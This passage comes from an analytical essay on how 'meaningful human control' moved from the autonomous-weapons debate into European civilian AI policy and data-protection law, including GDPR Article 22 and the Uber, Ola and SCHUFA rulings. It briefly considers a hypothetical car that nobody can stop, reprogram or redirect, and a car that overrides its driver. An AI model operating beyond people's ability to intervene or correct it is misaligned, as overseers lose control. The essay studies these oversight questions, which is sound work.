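The scale doesn't determine which reasons should take priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example of a policy with two rules. The car rules out any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then follows the nearest of those that remain. They imagine a driver, Lucy, who is steering by hand through fog when her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, overriding her steering in favour of her wish to get home safely. Another driver, John, reaches the same wreck and tries to drive past. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the law requires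 him to.

John has lost control of his car, which is under human control only in the sense that it follows the legislators. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't necessarily recommend such a car, and say that another policy could rank the driver's wishes higher. But the example shows that the account can count a car as under human control even when its driver is not in control.

### Four properties for engineers

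An engineer can't easily design for "relevant moral reasons". A Delft group that included van den Hoven therefore translated the two conditions into four properties in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021). The paper illustrates the properties with an automated car and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify the situations in which a system *ought* to operate, its explicit "moral operational design domain", and to keep the system within them. People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other. If the driver thinks the car is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is driving. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and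 the program need a shared representation of what competence means for the job.

Another property links three quantities. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability to use it:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A manager who may reject the program's recommendations but simply approves them has authority but uses little ability. The same test could apply to a surgeon who can stop a robot but can't see what it is about to cut.

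The last property lets an outsider inspect the tracing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a forward link, in which anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. The backward link runs from any outcome to the human decisions behind it, so people must record those decisions. The researchers admit that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition. In the pedestrian example, the maker would have to record who chose the training pictures and who approved the result.

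Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list discussions of meaningful human control for surgical robots, medical diagnosis, convoys of automated trucks, smart homes and content moderation. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports that researchers have also applied the Delft framework to military drones. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which proposes a framework for autonomous weapons, cites the Delft work when discussing operators who don't understand well enough what their system can do.

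### Whose reasons count?

The definition of tracking requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left this open, because it is a moral choice that depends on the setting. They suggest that a car should follow all the official traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar reading of them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), an overview of the field, likewise notes that tracking is not value-neutral.

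Whether a system passes can depend on which reason is treated as relevant. Suppose the chief engineer in the car example released the faulty software early to beat a competitor. If that is the relevant reason, the car tracked it, just as the unlawful weapon tracked its commander's, but if the relevant reason is the pedestrian's safety, the car failed to track it. Two people who agree on every fact about the collision could therefore disagree about whether the car was under meaningful human control.

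Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks part of the trouble is that "reason" has two meanings. A *motivating* reason is what leads someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain and the wish to stay dry. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If the day will be dry, someone who expects rain may have a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that their account needs normative reasons, because the original theory of responsibility does. Drug addicts, for example, act on powerful motives but lack the ability to respond to good reasons for stopping.

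This is a problem for anyone who uses tracking to find out who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The fact that a collision would hurt the pedestrian is then equally a reason for the driver, the maker and the road authority. We therefore can't determine which of them is responsible from whether the car responded to that reason.

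Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to one side of a large dispute in ethics. They can return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the account. Or they can rely on the tracing condition alone for responsibility, the option Veluwenkamp prefers. The car example supports this choice because all three parties had the same reason and only the tracing condition distinguished them.

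Kozlovski raises a further problem. Even weighing all the reasons may not single out one best action. There might be equally good reasons for a car to pass close to a cyclist and to brake sharply in front of a van. Kozlovski, who treats tracking as a form of the AI alignment problem, holds that an arbitrary choice is not a proper response to reasons. When the reasons don't decide the matter, it is unclear what a proper response would be, or how a responsible person could later justify it. People could perhaps choose a tie-breaking rule in advance and take responsibility for it. This would help with foreseeable conflicts, but not with every conflict that arises on the road.

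### Control without tracking, and tracking without control

Wood (2026) argues that a device can be under someone's control without tracking their moral reasons. Wood's example is a smart thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature to suit. The owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill in the cold. The owner has a moral reason to keep the room warm, but the thermostat doesn't respond to it. Wood says the thermostat is still under meaningful human control and the owner has simply been forgetful.

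Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the owner is part of the system, which as a whole failed to respond to the colleague's needs. But then any forgetful person would lose meaningful control over their tools, when it seems more natural to say that they controlled the tools badly. Wood's example suggests that tracking measures both whether people have control and how well they use it.

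Wood agrees with them that control doesn't require live supervision. People can set limits on a weapon's use before they launch it, so that it extends their will instead of replacing it. The dispute is over whether these limits are enough, or whether the system must also respond to morally important changes that its user didn't foresee. The two sides would disagree about Harpy and the hospital if the commander had set careful limits and the radar had moved within those limits.

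The opposite case may be more troubling. Suppose a car always responds correctly to every normative reason, but nobody can stop, reprogram or redirect it. On Veluwenkamp's reading, it satisfies tracking. It could also satisfy tracing if its designer understands it and accepts responsibility for releasing it. Yet once the car is on the road, no one can control it in any ordinary sense.

The 2018 wording provides some protection, because under it a system's behaviour should change when people's reasons change. If the public came to want slower traffic, this car would have to slow down. Veluwenkamp's reading weakens that protection, since the car would follow what people have good reason to want, regardless of what they actually want. Under the motivating reading, the car would follow the reasons people actually have, including bad ones. The property of ability and authority in Cavalcante Siebert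 and colleagues' list is a better safeguard, because it requires that people can intervene. It probably belongs in the definition of control, whichever reading of "reasons" one prefers.

### Can anyone test it?

Testing whether a car responds to facts is fairly straightforward in principle. An engineer can place the same pedestrian at a crossing, between crossings and in the rain, and see whether the car brakes each time. Testing whether it responds to the relevant *reasons* is harder, because someone must first decide which reasons are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees, so a test would also need a pass mark.

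Researchers are working on such tests. *CARE Drive* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, respond to human reasons when used for driving. Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), also tries to put the account into practice.

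*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment, which measured what drivers experience. In a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated run the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The driver and the automation steered together in half of these runs, while in the other half the automation stopped steering whenever the driver pushed the wheel hard enough. After each run, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, understood by the car and responsible.

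George and colleagues confirmed one of the fifteen links they had predicted between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car was following a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, so a well-tuned steering wheel can evidently make drivers feel understood by a machine that doesn't understand or adapt to them.

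Contrary to prediction, drivers who took longer to react to the failure reported more control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. They acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't show that a system meets the conditions. They also didn't measure whether anyone could trace the car's actions back to a responsible person.

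The sample was small and consisted mostly of students and researchers at Delft, so George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method. Much of the work on the account comes from the same university, which now has a Centre for Meaningful Human Control. Tests by people with less of a stake in the theory would be more persuasive.

### Does tracing only find someone to blame?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and that finding a culprit afterwards is only part of its purpose. They therefore reject the idea that a company could satisfy tracing by naming an employee to take the blame when something goes wrong.

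Kozlovski applies the point to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Candidates for responsibility included the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed the car on public roads, and Uber itself. Kozlovski argues that arbitrarily picking one of them would not achieve tracing, because the responsible person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible to act.

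The simulator study may help explain why the weaker reading is tempting. Drivers rated their responsibility highly in both steering modes. George and colleagues conclude that telling drivers beforehand that they were responsible was enough for them to accept it, even though the system's limits may have made that responsibility hard to fulfil. A carmaker can therefore make drivers feel responsible with just a notice on the dashboard, but giving them the ability to fulfil that responsibility is much harder. The simulator drivers couldn't use the brakes, so under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule they should have been responsible only for the steering.

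## European ethics bodies as carriers of the phrase

The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) is the clearest case of a civilian text borrowing from the weapons debate. It comes from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent panel that advises the European Commission. Van den Hoven, the Delft philosopher, was one of the group's fifteen members, and TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) names him as the statement's sole rapporteur, the member who leads the drafting. The statement is dated 9 March 2018, and his paper with Santoni de Sio had appeared that February.

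### What the 2018 statement borrowed

The group wrote that meaningful human control was "first suggested for constraining the development and utilisation of future weapon systems". In a footnote, it credits "NGO Article 36, 2015". The phrase originated two years before that date, but the footnote names a source, which is the best grade of evidence.

The group applied the principle to self-driving cars as well as weapons, on the grounds that "there seems to exist a broad consensus" in both debates that such control is essential for moral responsibility. This overstated the agreement. A few weeks earlier, van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio had observed that people used the phrase almost only in arguments about banning weapons, and the group's passage cites nobody who had applied it to cars. The group also wrote that a majority of the CCW's parties had endorsed the principle. Some governments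 did support it, but the parties had never adopted it. Readers in Brussels could easily have thought the phrase was more settled than it was among those parties.

The statement gives one reason for discussing weapons and civilian machines together: their software is "not very different". The group also changed the purpose of control. Article 36 used the phrase to set a minimum below which an attack is unacceptable, whereas the ethics group used it to mean that humans "should ultimately remain in control, and thus be morally responsible". The word "ultimately" allows a person's control to be distant from what the machine does, and the statement omits the Delft conditions of tracking and tracing, which would have limited that distance. The group did see that control might exist in name only, since it asked whether people would become moral "crumple zones", put there just to absorb liability.

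For decisions about people, the group used different wording. It argued that human dignity requires "meaningful human intervention and participation" in matters that concern human beings, because it is wrong to manage people the way we manage objects or data. It also mentioned a possible right to "meaningful human contact". Suppose a housing office uses a program that grants or refuses every claim without an official seeing it. The program makes no mistakes, and a named manager accepts responsibility for everything it does. The argument from responsibility gives little reason to object to this office, but the argument from dignity still applies because no person takes part in the decisions.

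The statement ends with nine principles, none of which includes the phrase "meaningful human control", so anyone who worked from the list alone would have missed it. The closest is the principle of autonomy, under which people must be able to choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions" to a machine and to intervene or stop it.

### Command over whether to use AI at all

Nine months earlier, on 31 May 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee had used a different term. In its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other organised interests, called for a "human-in-command" approach. In the committee's press release, the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller of the workers' group, said that people should keep control over machines "at all times", and not only in a technical sense. She said they should also decide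 "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which jobs, care and medical decisions to hand over to AI.

The housing office could pass this test even though nobody looks at individual claims, because its managers chose to install the program, decided which claims it would handle and can withdraw it. Muller later described a stricter version, which Agence Europe reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. Under it, a human should take high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help, and a machine should take other decisions only if a human can explain them. The office would fail this version if refusing someone housing support counts as high-risk, or if its staff can't explain the refusals.

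The committee knew about the weapons campaign. Warfare was one of the eleven areas of concern in its opinion, and *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that the opinion supported a ban on autonomous weapons. This is evidence that the same body addressed both weapons and civilian AI, but not that it took its phrase from the campaign. "Command" sounds military, but Muller explained it with examples from work and health care, so the term may come more from labour politics than from the weapons talks in Geneva.

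### How Parliament extended the phrase

The European Parliament first used "meaningful human control" for weapons. Its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), adopted by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions, asked for a common EU position ensuring such control over "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of individual targets. Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, quotes a further condition, "including during deployment". Members wrote the resolution for the weapons talks, so the phrase did not move between fields.

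They also described lethal autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control over the critical functions. By that description, Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, is autonomous only if its crew's control is not "meaningful", and nobody can determine that without defining the word.

One rival draft did define it. Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018), in *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, wrote for the centre-right group that control is meaningful if the operator can change the system's task or "terminate an engagement" to comply with humanitarian law. This definition requires only that a person can redirect or stop an attack, whereas Article 36 had asked what the person knew before starting it. Harpy would therefore qualify if engineers gave it a radio link, even if the crew knew nothing about the radar it was diving on.

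In January 2021, a European Parliament resolution applied a similar idea much more broadly. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the Parliament's summary of the resolution, members demanded meaningful human control over civilian as well as military AI. They said someone must always be able to "correct, halt or disable" a system that behaves unexpectedly or that outsiders interfere with.

The drafting history shows how the phrase came to cover civilian AI. *15 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2013(INI)* (2020), on Parltrack, a site that records the Parliament's work, includes a September 2020 amendment to the paragraph on control, which then covered only "all military uses of AI". By December, when the Legal Affairs Committee approved its report by 16 votes to 4, the paragraph also covered civil uses. The resolution does not credit the civilian part to anyone, but it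 recalls Parliament's earlier position on weapons without meaningful human control. Together with the successive drafts, which show members extending a military rule, this is nearly as strong evidence of where the civilian part came from as a named source would be.

The rule also became easier to satisfy. The housing office complies as long as someone can correct the program or switch it off. No official has to know anything about a claimant or approve a refusal before it takes effect. Another paragraph required that people keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and that the responsible person be identifiable, but the office could meet that requirement by naming a manager.

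The 2021 resolution passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, a far narrower margin than in 2018. The 274 members who voted against it did not necessarily oppose human control of civilian AI. The centre-left S&D Group, for example, wanted "human oversight" of both military AI and AI used by public authorities. It complained that the far-right group, whose member Gilles Lebreton had led the work on the report, was using it to blur Parliament's call for a complete ban on killer robots.

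The European Parliament's press releases did not use the phrase consistently. In December 2020 Parliament announced that AI systems should be under "meaningful human control". The January release, republished in WiredGov's *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for "human control" of AI in general and used "meaningful" only for defence. The summary of the adopted resolution still applies the word to both, so the January wording does not show that members had dropped it for civilian AI.

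### Human control and the right to life

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. A committee of its parliamentary assembly addressed autonomous weapons in a report by Damien Cottier, a Swiss member. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and their necessary apprehension*, credits Article 36 and repeats its three requirements of 2013. The report introduced the phrase to a new institution but did not extend it to civilian uses, because it covers only weapons in armed conflict.

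The English text once calls Article 36's concept "significant" human control. This is probably a translation from French, in which *significatif* can mean "meaningful". One amendment to the Parliament's 2021 resolution also uses "significant human control". Because European bodies draft in several languages, a search of their English texts for the exact phrase will miss some borrowings.

Cottier rejected the strictest definitions of meaningful human control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area and the ability to react to any change there. Cottier replied that people have used weapons without a live view of the target at least since the catapult. In Cottier's account, a commander needs adequate information and may rely on decisions made by others in the chain of command.

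The report's most original argument draws on human-rights cases. Article 2 of the Convention allows the state to use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary". In a case about the East German border, where mines and automatic guns killed people trying to escape, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life. Cottier concludes from this case that someone must assess the need for force each time a weapon is used, because otherwise the killing becomes automatic and indiscriminate.

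In another case, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot suspected members of the IRA because they honestly but wrongly believed that the shooting was necessary. The court found a violation in how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation, but not in the soldiers' own actions. Cottier doubts that a state could use the defence of honest belief for an autonomous weapon, because a machine has no honest beliefs and whatever its operator believed at launch may no longer be reasonable when the weapon fires. Human supervision could keep the operator's belief up to date. By this reasoning, the commander whose munition hits a radar beside a hospital in the fourth hour of its flight can't rely on what the district looked like at launch.

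This argument for human control starts from the right to life and owes little to the Geneva talks. How far it applies in war is uncertain, because the court reads Article 2 in the light of humanitarian law once an armed conflict is under way. Border guarding and anti-terrorist operations are much closer to policing. The argument is therefore strongest for autonomous weapons used in policing, which Cottier set aside for a separate report.

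### Where "control" gave way to "oversight"

In March 2018 the Commission announced that it would set up an expert group to draft ethics guidelines for AI, "building on the recent statement" by the ethics group, according to WiredGov (2018). TU Delft called the statement the cornerstone of the guidelines. The High-Level Expert Group published its guidelines in April 2019, and Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI* reports that they set out seven requirements. The first was "human agency and oversight". The drafters built on the statement's nine principles, which did not include "meaningful human control".

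The drafters had certainly come across the phrase. The guidelines deal with autonomous weapons separately, in a short passage on especially worrying uses of AI. This passage endorses Parliament's resolution of September 2018 and repeats its description of the weapons, which ranges from missiles capable of selective targeting to machines that learn whom, when and where to fight. Cottier later complained that the guidelines' definition included weapons that armies have long used. The description taken from Parliament may well be the cause.

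So the expert group knew what Parliament had demanded for weapons, but wrote "oversight" rather than "control" for civilian AI. It did not explain the choice. The closest it came to a reason was its remark that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. The guidelines add that, other things being equal, a system that people can oversee less needs more testing and stricter governance. A developer can therefore compensate for weak oversight with other safeguards. Article 36's threshold does not allow this, because an attack with less than the minimum human control is unacceptable however well engineers have tested the weapon.

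The amendments to Parliament's 2021 resolution give some idea of how politicians used "control" and "oversight". Vázquez Lázara proposed requiring "meaningful human control" of military AI and asked for "effective human oversight" where AI might bias a public authority's decisions. Other members did not divide the terms this way. Parltrack records proposals for "human oversight" in combat and for "human supervision" of everything AI does. In one amendment, members argued that the EU should ban all autonomous weapons immediately because "meaningful human oversight" of them was too hard to define or monitor, a weakness critics had also seen in "control".

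EU diplomats had a practical motive for keeping weapons policy separate from civilian AI policy. The European External Action Service's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* sets out the EU's 2018 position that humans must exert control over the lethal weapons they use, but that weapons policy should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI. This position may have discouraged officials from applying "meaningful human control", a phrase associated with banning weapons, to products that the EU wanted companies to build, though no drafter is on record as giving that reason. Article 14 of the AI Act later used the term "oversight".

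UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, also uses "oversight". Its section on "human oversight and determination" states that people may choose to rely on AI but can't pass ultimate responsibility to it, and that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". This rule would apply to weapons, but also to a hospital program that decides which patient gets the last ventilator. "As a rule" leaves room for exceptions, such as a car that has to brake before anyone can react. The clause cites no source from the weapons debate, so it stays in the lowest grade of evidence despite its subject.

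| Text | Exact term | What it applies to | Evidence of borrowing from the weapons debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic and Social Committee, 2017 | "human-in-command" | Whether, when and how people use AI | Shared institution |
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2018 | "Meaningful Human Control" | Weapons and self-driving cars | Named source: Article 36 |
| European Parliament, 2018 | "meaningful human control" | Selecting and attacking targets | None needed: a text about weapons |
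| Expert group's guidelines, 2019 | "human agency and oversight" | AI systems in general | Shared people |
| European Parliament, 2021 | "meaningful human control" | Military and civil AI | Shared institution, supported by successive drafts |
| UNESCO, 2021 | "human oversight and determination" | AI in general, with a rule on life-and-death decisions | Look-alike wording |
| Cottier, 2023 | "meaningful human control" | Lethal weapons in armed conflict | Named source: Article 36, with no civilian use |

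### People who took part in both debates

Van den Hoven is the only person here whose path from the weapons debate to European policy can be fully traced. Roff and Moyes cited his work in their weapons briefing, and within two years he had applied the phrase to cars and brought it to Brussels.

Muller was rapporteur for the 2017 opinion and then joined the Commission's expert group, whose guidelines adopted "human-in-command" as one of three forms of oversight. The opinion came first and used the same unusual hyphenated term, so she or her committee very probably supplied it. EU Reporter quotes her as saying that the Commission's plan for the group took up her committee's requests, though she had an interest in saying so. Because the opinion was also a civilian text, this link makes it less likely that the guidelines took "command" directly from the military.

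Other members of the expert group had connections to the weapons debate. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which paid for Roff's research on meaningful human control. The roboticist Raja Chatila spoke as an expert at the Council of Europe committee's hearing on autonomous weapons in November 2021, where he warned that people place too much faith in computer output. That hearing came more than two years after the guidelines, so it isn't evidence that Chatila brought anything from the weapons debate into them. Noel Sharkey, the president of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, used civilian evidence at the same hearing, citing algorithmic bias in policing, health and social protection as a reason to distrust autonomous weapons.

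### How common human control had become by 2020

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, found the theme "human control of technology" in 69% of 36 prominent statements of AI principles. Fairness appeared in all 36, and privacy and accountability in nearly all.

The 69% figure counts a theme rather than an exact phrase. The theme includes general calls for human control, the right to have a person review an automated decision, and the right to opt out of one. A bank that lets customers appeal to a member of staff would count, even if it can't stop its software from making the initial decision. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many organisations wanted anything like Article 36's minimum.

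By 2020, someone drafting rules for a bank or a hospital could find "human control" in dozens of civilian documents without having heard of the talks in Geneva. In later texts, those two words alone are therefore almost no evidence of a military origin. The full phrase "meaningful human control" is still worth investigating, although from March 2018 a drafter could also have found it in a civilian document from Brussels.

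## "Meaningful" human involvement in data-protection law

Europe's data-protection regulators asked for "meaningful" human involvement five months before the European ethics group published its 2018 statement. They were interpreting Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and wanted to stop organisations from avoiding it by having someone simply approve automated decisions.

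Article 22 restricts any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone housing benefit has a legal effect, and automatically rejecting an online application for credit is similarly significant. An organisation may let a computer take such decisions alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

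### How one click could defeat the rule

Suppose a housing office's program scores claims, and an official approves every result without opening the file. On a literal reading, Article 22 doesn't apply, because a person took part in each decision and so none was "solely" automated. The office has avoided the rule by employing one official, whose approval leaves the claimants no better off.

An even more literal reading would leave the rule with nothing to cover. Discussing Article 22's predecessor in *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) pointed out that people write every program, so one could argue that no decision is ever wholly automated. Bygrave therefore proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated if no person actively exercises "any real influence on the outcome".

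The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data-protection authorities, took a similar view in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (draft 2017, final version 2018). An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

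A reviewer needs both authority and competence to meet the test, but different people may have them. A junior official may understand the program well but need a signature to depart from it, from a manager who may not know what its score measures.

The final guidelines also tell organisations to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data. The draft did not include this advice.

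### What the reviewer must be able to judge

The draft guidelines called for reviewers to consider "all the available input and output data". Privacy International's *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2017) objected that this isn't always feasible with machine learning and wouldn't prove meaningful involvement even when it is. A reviewer can read every figure in a file and still be unable to tell whether the score is biased. Privacy International wanted reviewers who could determine whether a profile was accurate, fair and non-discriminatory, which would require technical training and a system whose output they could interpret.

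The Working Party changed the wording to "all the relevant data" but did not adopt this higher standard. It also left open Privacy International's harder question of whether decisions made by a model nobody can interpret always fall under Article 22. If they do, a bank using such a model couldn't avoid the rule by adding reviewers, however skilled.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank funded by a law firm and 56 companies, wanted a looser test. It said human intervention was "highly contextual" and could happen at any time in the process, including as a review of how the algorithm works. On that view, an engineer who audits the housing program once a year might count as the human involved in thousands of decisions. But the think tank also said intervention must relate to a specific instance of automated decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with an annual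 audit.

Ekelhof and Article 36 had disagreed about much the same question in the weapons debate. Ekelhof found human control in mission planning, while Article 36 insisted on control over individual attacks. The Working Party's position was closer to Article 36's. Its final guidelines describe an automated loan decision as one that reaches the applicant "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". The draft had said only "without any meaningful human input", and an engineer's audit might have counted as such input.

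### The button-presser at a desk

The official who approves every housing file is in much the same position as the person Roff and Moyes describe, who presses a "fire" button just because a computer indicates it. Roff and Moyes's test and the regulators' test both require the person to understand what they are approving, have the information needed to judge it, and be able to change the result.

The weapons framework also requires someone to be accountable. The regulators' test of involvement doesn't, probably because the GDPR already makes the organisation answerable for its use of the data, regardless of which employee approved the decision. Timing also matters differently, because a housing office can reverse a refusal a week later and pay the arrears, but nobody can reverse a missile strike.

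The largest difference is in what follows from the answer:

| | An attack with a weapon | A decision about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Too little human involvement | The attack is unacceptable | Article 22 applies, so the decision needs a contract, a law or explicit consent |
| Enough human involvement | The attack must still comply with the law of war | Article 22 doesn't apply, but the rest of the GDPR does |

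The NGO Article 36 was setting a threshold for acceptable attacks, and no contract or consent form could make an attack below it acceptable. Data-protection regulators, by contrast, were deciding which rules apply to a decision. A lender can lawfully refuse credit through a solely automated process, and having an attentive clerk decide instead does not guarantee that the refusal is fair or based on accurate data.

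If a computer lawfully rejects an applicant under Article 22's contract exception, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the result. An applicant whose file received a barely adequate human review doesn't have these rights, because Article 22 doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. A stricter standard for what counts as meaningful therefore leaves more people with these rights.

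### Did the regulators know the weapons phrase?

The guidelines do not refer to the weapons debate. Their footnotes and reading list cite privacy regulators, the Council of Europe, a US Senate report on data brokers and academic work on the right to an explanation. The draft's reading list is very similar. In the consultation, Privacy International cited psychological research on "automation bias", people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over correct information from elsewhere, to support its point about deference to computers. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership discussed human intervention only as a data-protection issue.

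Missing citations alone prove little, but there is also positive evidence of an older civilian source. The rule goes back through a 1995 EU directive to a 1978 French law. Bygrave's reading of "solely" appeared thirteen years before Article 36 coined "meaningful human control". Bygrave also quotes the European Commission's fear, when the 1995 directive was being drafted, that an official might give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective result, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

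Bygrave's wording very probably reached the regulators. In April 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked organisations for views to inform the British contribution to the guidelines. The ICO's *Feedback request* (2017) suggested that "solely" covers cases where a human exercises "no real influence on the outcome", for example because the result isn't assessed by anyone "before being formalised as a decision". Bygrave had used those last six words in the same context, and although the ICO doesn't cite Bygrave, the match is probably not a coincidence. Six months later, the draft from the Working Party, of which the ICO was a member, described someone who applies profiles "without any actual influence on the result".

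The word "meaningful" probably has a civilian source as well, since the GDPR already required organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The resemblance to "meaningful human control" is therefore only a similarity of wording, which is the lowest grade of evidence for borrowing, and there is good evidence that the regulators arrived at their test independently. The two debates converged, most likely because they faced the same problem, which is that an organisation required to involve a person can comply most easily by involving someone who has no influence on the outcome.

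The ethics group may even have borrowed from data protection. Its March 2018 call for "meaningful human intervention" resembles the guidelines' mention of "meaningful intervention carried out by humans" before a bank grants a mortgage. But the evidence for this borrowing is also only similar wording.

### Uber and Ola: who reviewed the drivers?

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said that staff in its risk team had investigated manually. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges considered the staff's role little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, so there was too little evidence that they had really intervened.

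This is close to the Working Party's requirement of competence, with the burden of proof on the company. The judges wanted to know what Uber's reviewers were able to do, so showing that it had a review team wasn't enough. The ruling doesn't establish that the reviewers were careless, since they may have studied each file properly but left Uber with no way to prove it.

Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid. No person took part in these decisions, so there was no question of whether human review was meaningful. The appeal court also ordered Ola to explain the earnings profiles and fraud-probability scores it used in automated decisions about drivers.

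The drivers mainly won information. Under the GDPR, people subject to solely automated decisions can ask about the logic behind them, and a driver who learns why the software flagged them for fraud can dispute it. But a finding that no human meaningfully took part doesn't show that the flag was wrong or, by itself, restore the driver's account.

### SCHUFA: when one organisation scores and another decides

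In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about a lending decision split between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that it merely informed the lenders, who made the decisions.

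The Court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. Without this ruling, Article 22 might not have protected the woman, because a bank employee's involvement could have taken the refusal outside it, and the agency that knew how the score worked would have said that it had decided nothing.

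The Court also settled a dispute from the 2017 consultation by agreeing with the Article 29 Working Party that Article 22 is a general prohibition. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership had wanted it to be a right that people must invoke, which would have allowed automated decisions until someone objected.

The Court of Justice examined how much influence the score had, which can catch cases that the Amsterdam judges' focus on the reviewers would miss. Privacy International had given the example of American judges who see a computer's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. These judges have full authority over the decision, but the score may still determine it in practice. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a person's formal power to make the final decision is not enough to exempt the score from the rules on automated decisions.

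However, "draws strongly" is vague. It describes a lender whose staff follow a score without ever questioning it, like the button-presser, but also one whose staff follow it because they have tested it for years and found it reliable.

### Two hundred files a day

Suppose a reviewer at the housing office clears 200 files in an eight-hour day and overturns the program's recommendation in two of them. Even without breaks, the reviewer has an average of only 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each file. These figures suggest, but don't prove, that the reviewer is approving recommendations without properly considering them.

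The overturn rate depends on how often the program is wrong. Suppose it recommends refusing 40 of the 200 claims, and both of the reviewer's changes correct wrongful refusals. If an independent team rechecked the 40 files and found no other mistakes, the reviewer would have caught every wrongful refusal. If the team found 20 mistakes in total, the reviewer would have caught 10% of them and left 18 people without money they were owed. The daily report would show 200 files and two changes in both cases.

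A higher overturn rate isn't necessarily better, since a reviewer who rejected recommendations at random would change many results without improving them overall. For the same reason, managers shouldn't set a quota of overturned decisions. Slipping in some files with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches would be more useful.

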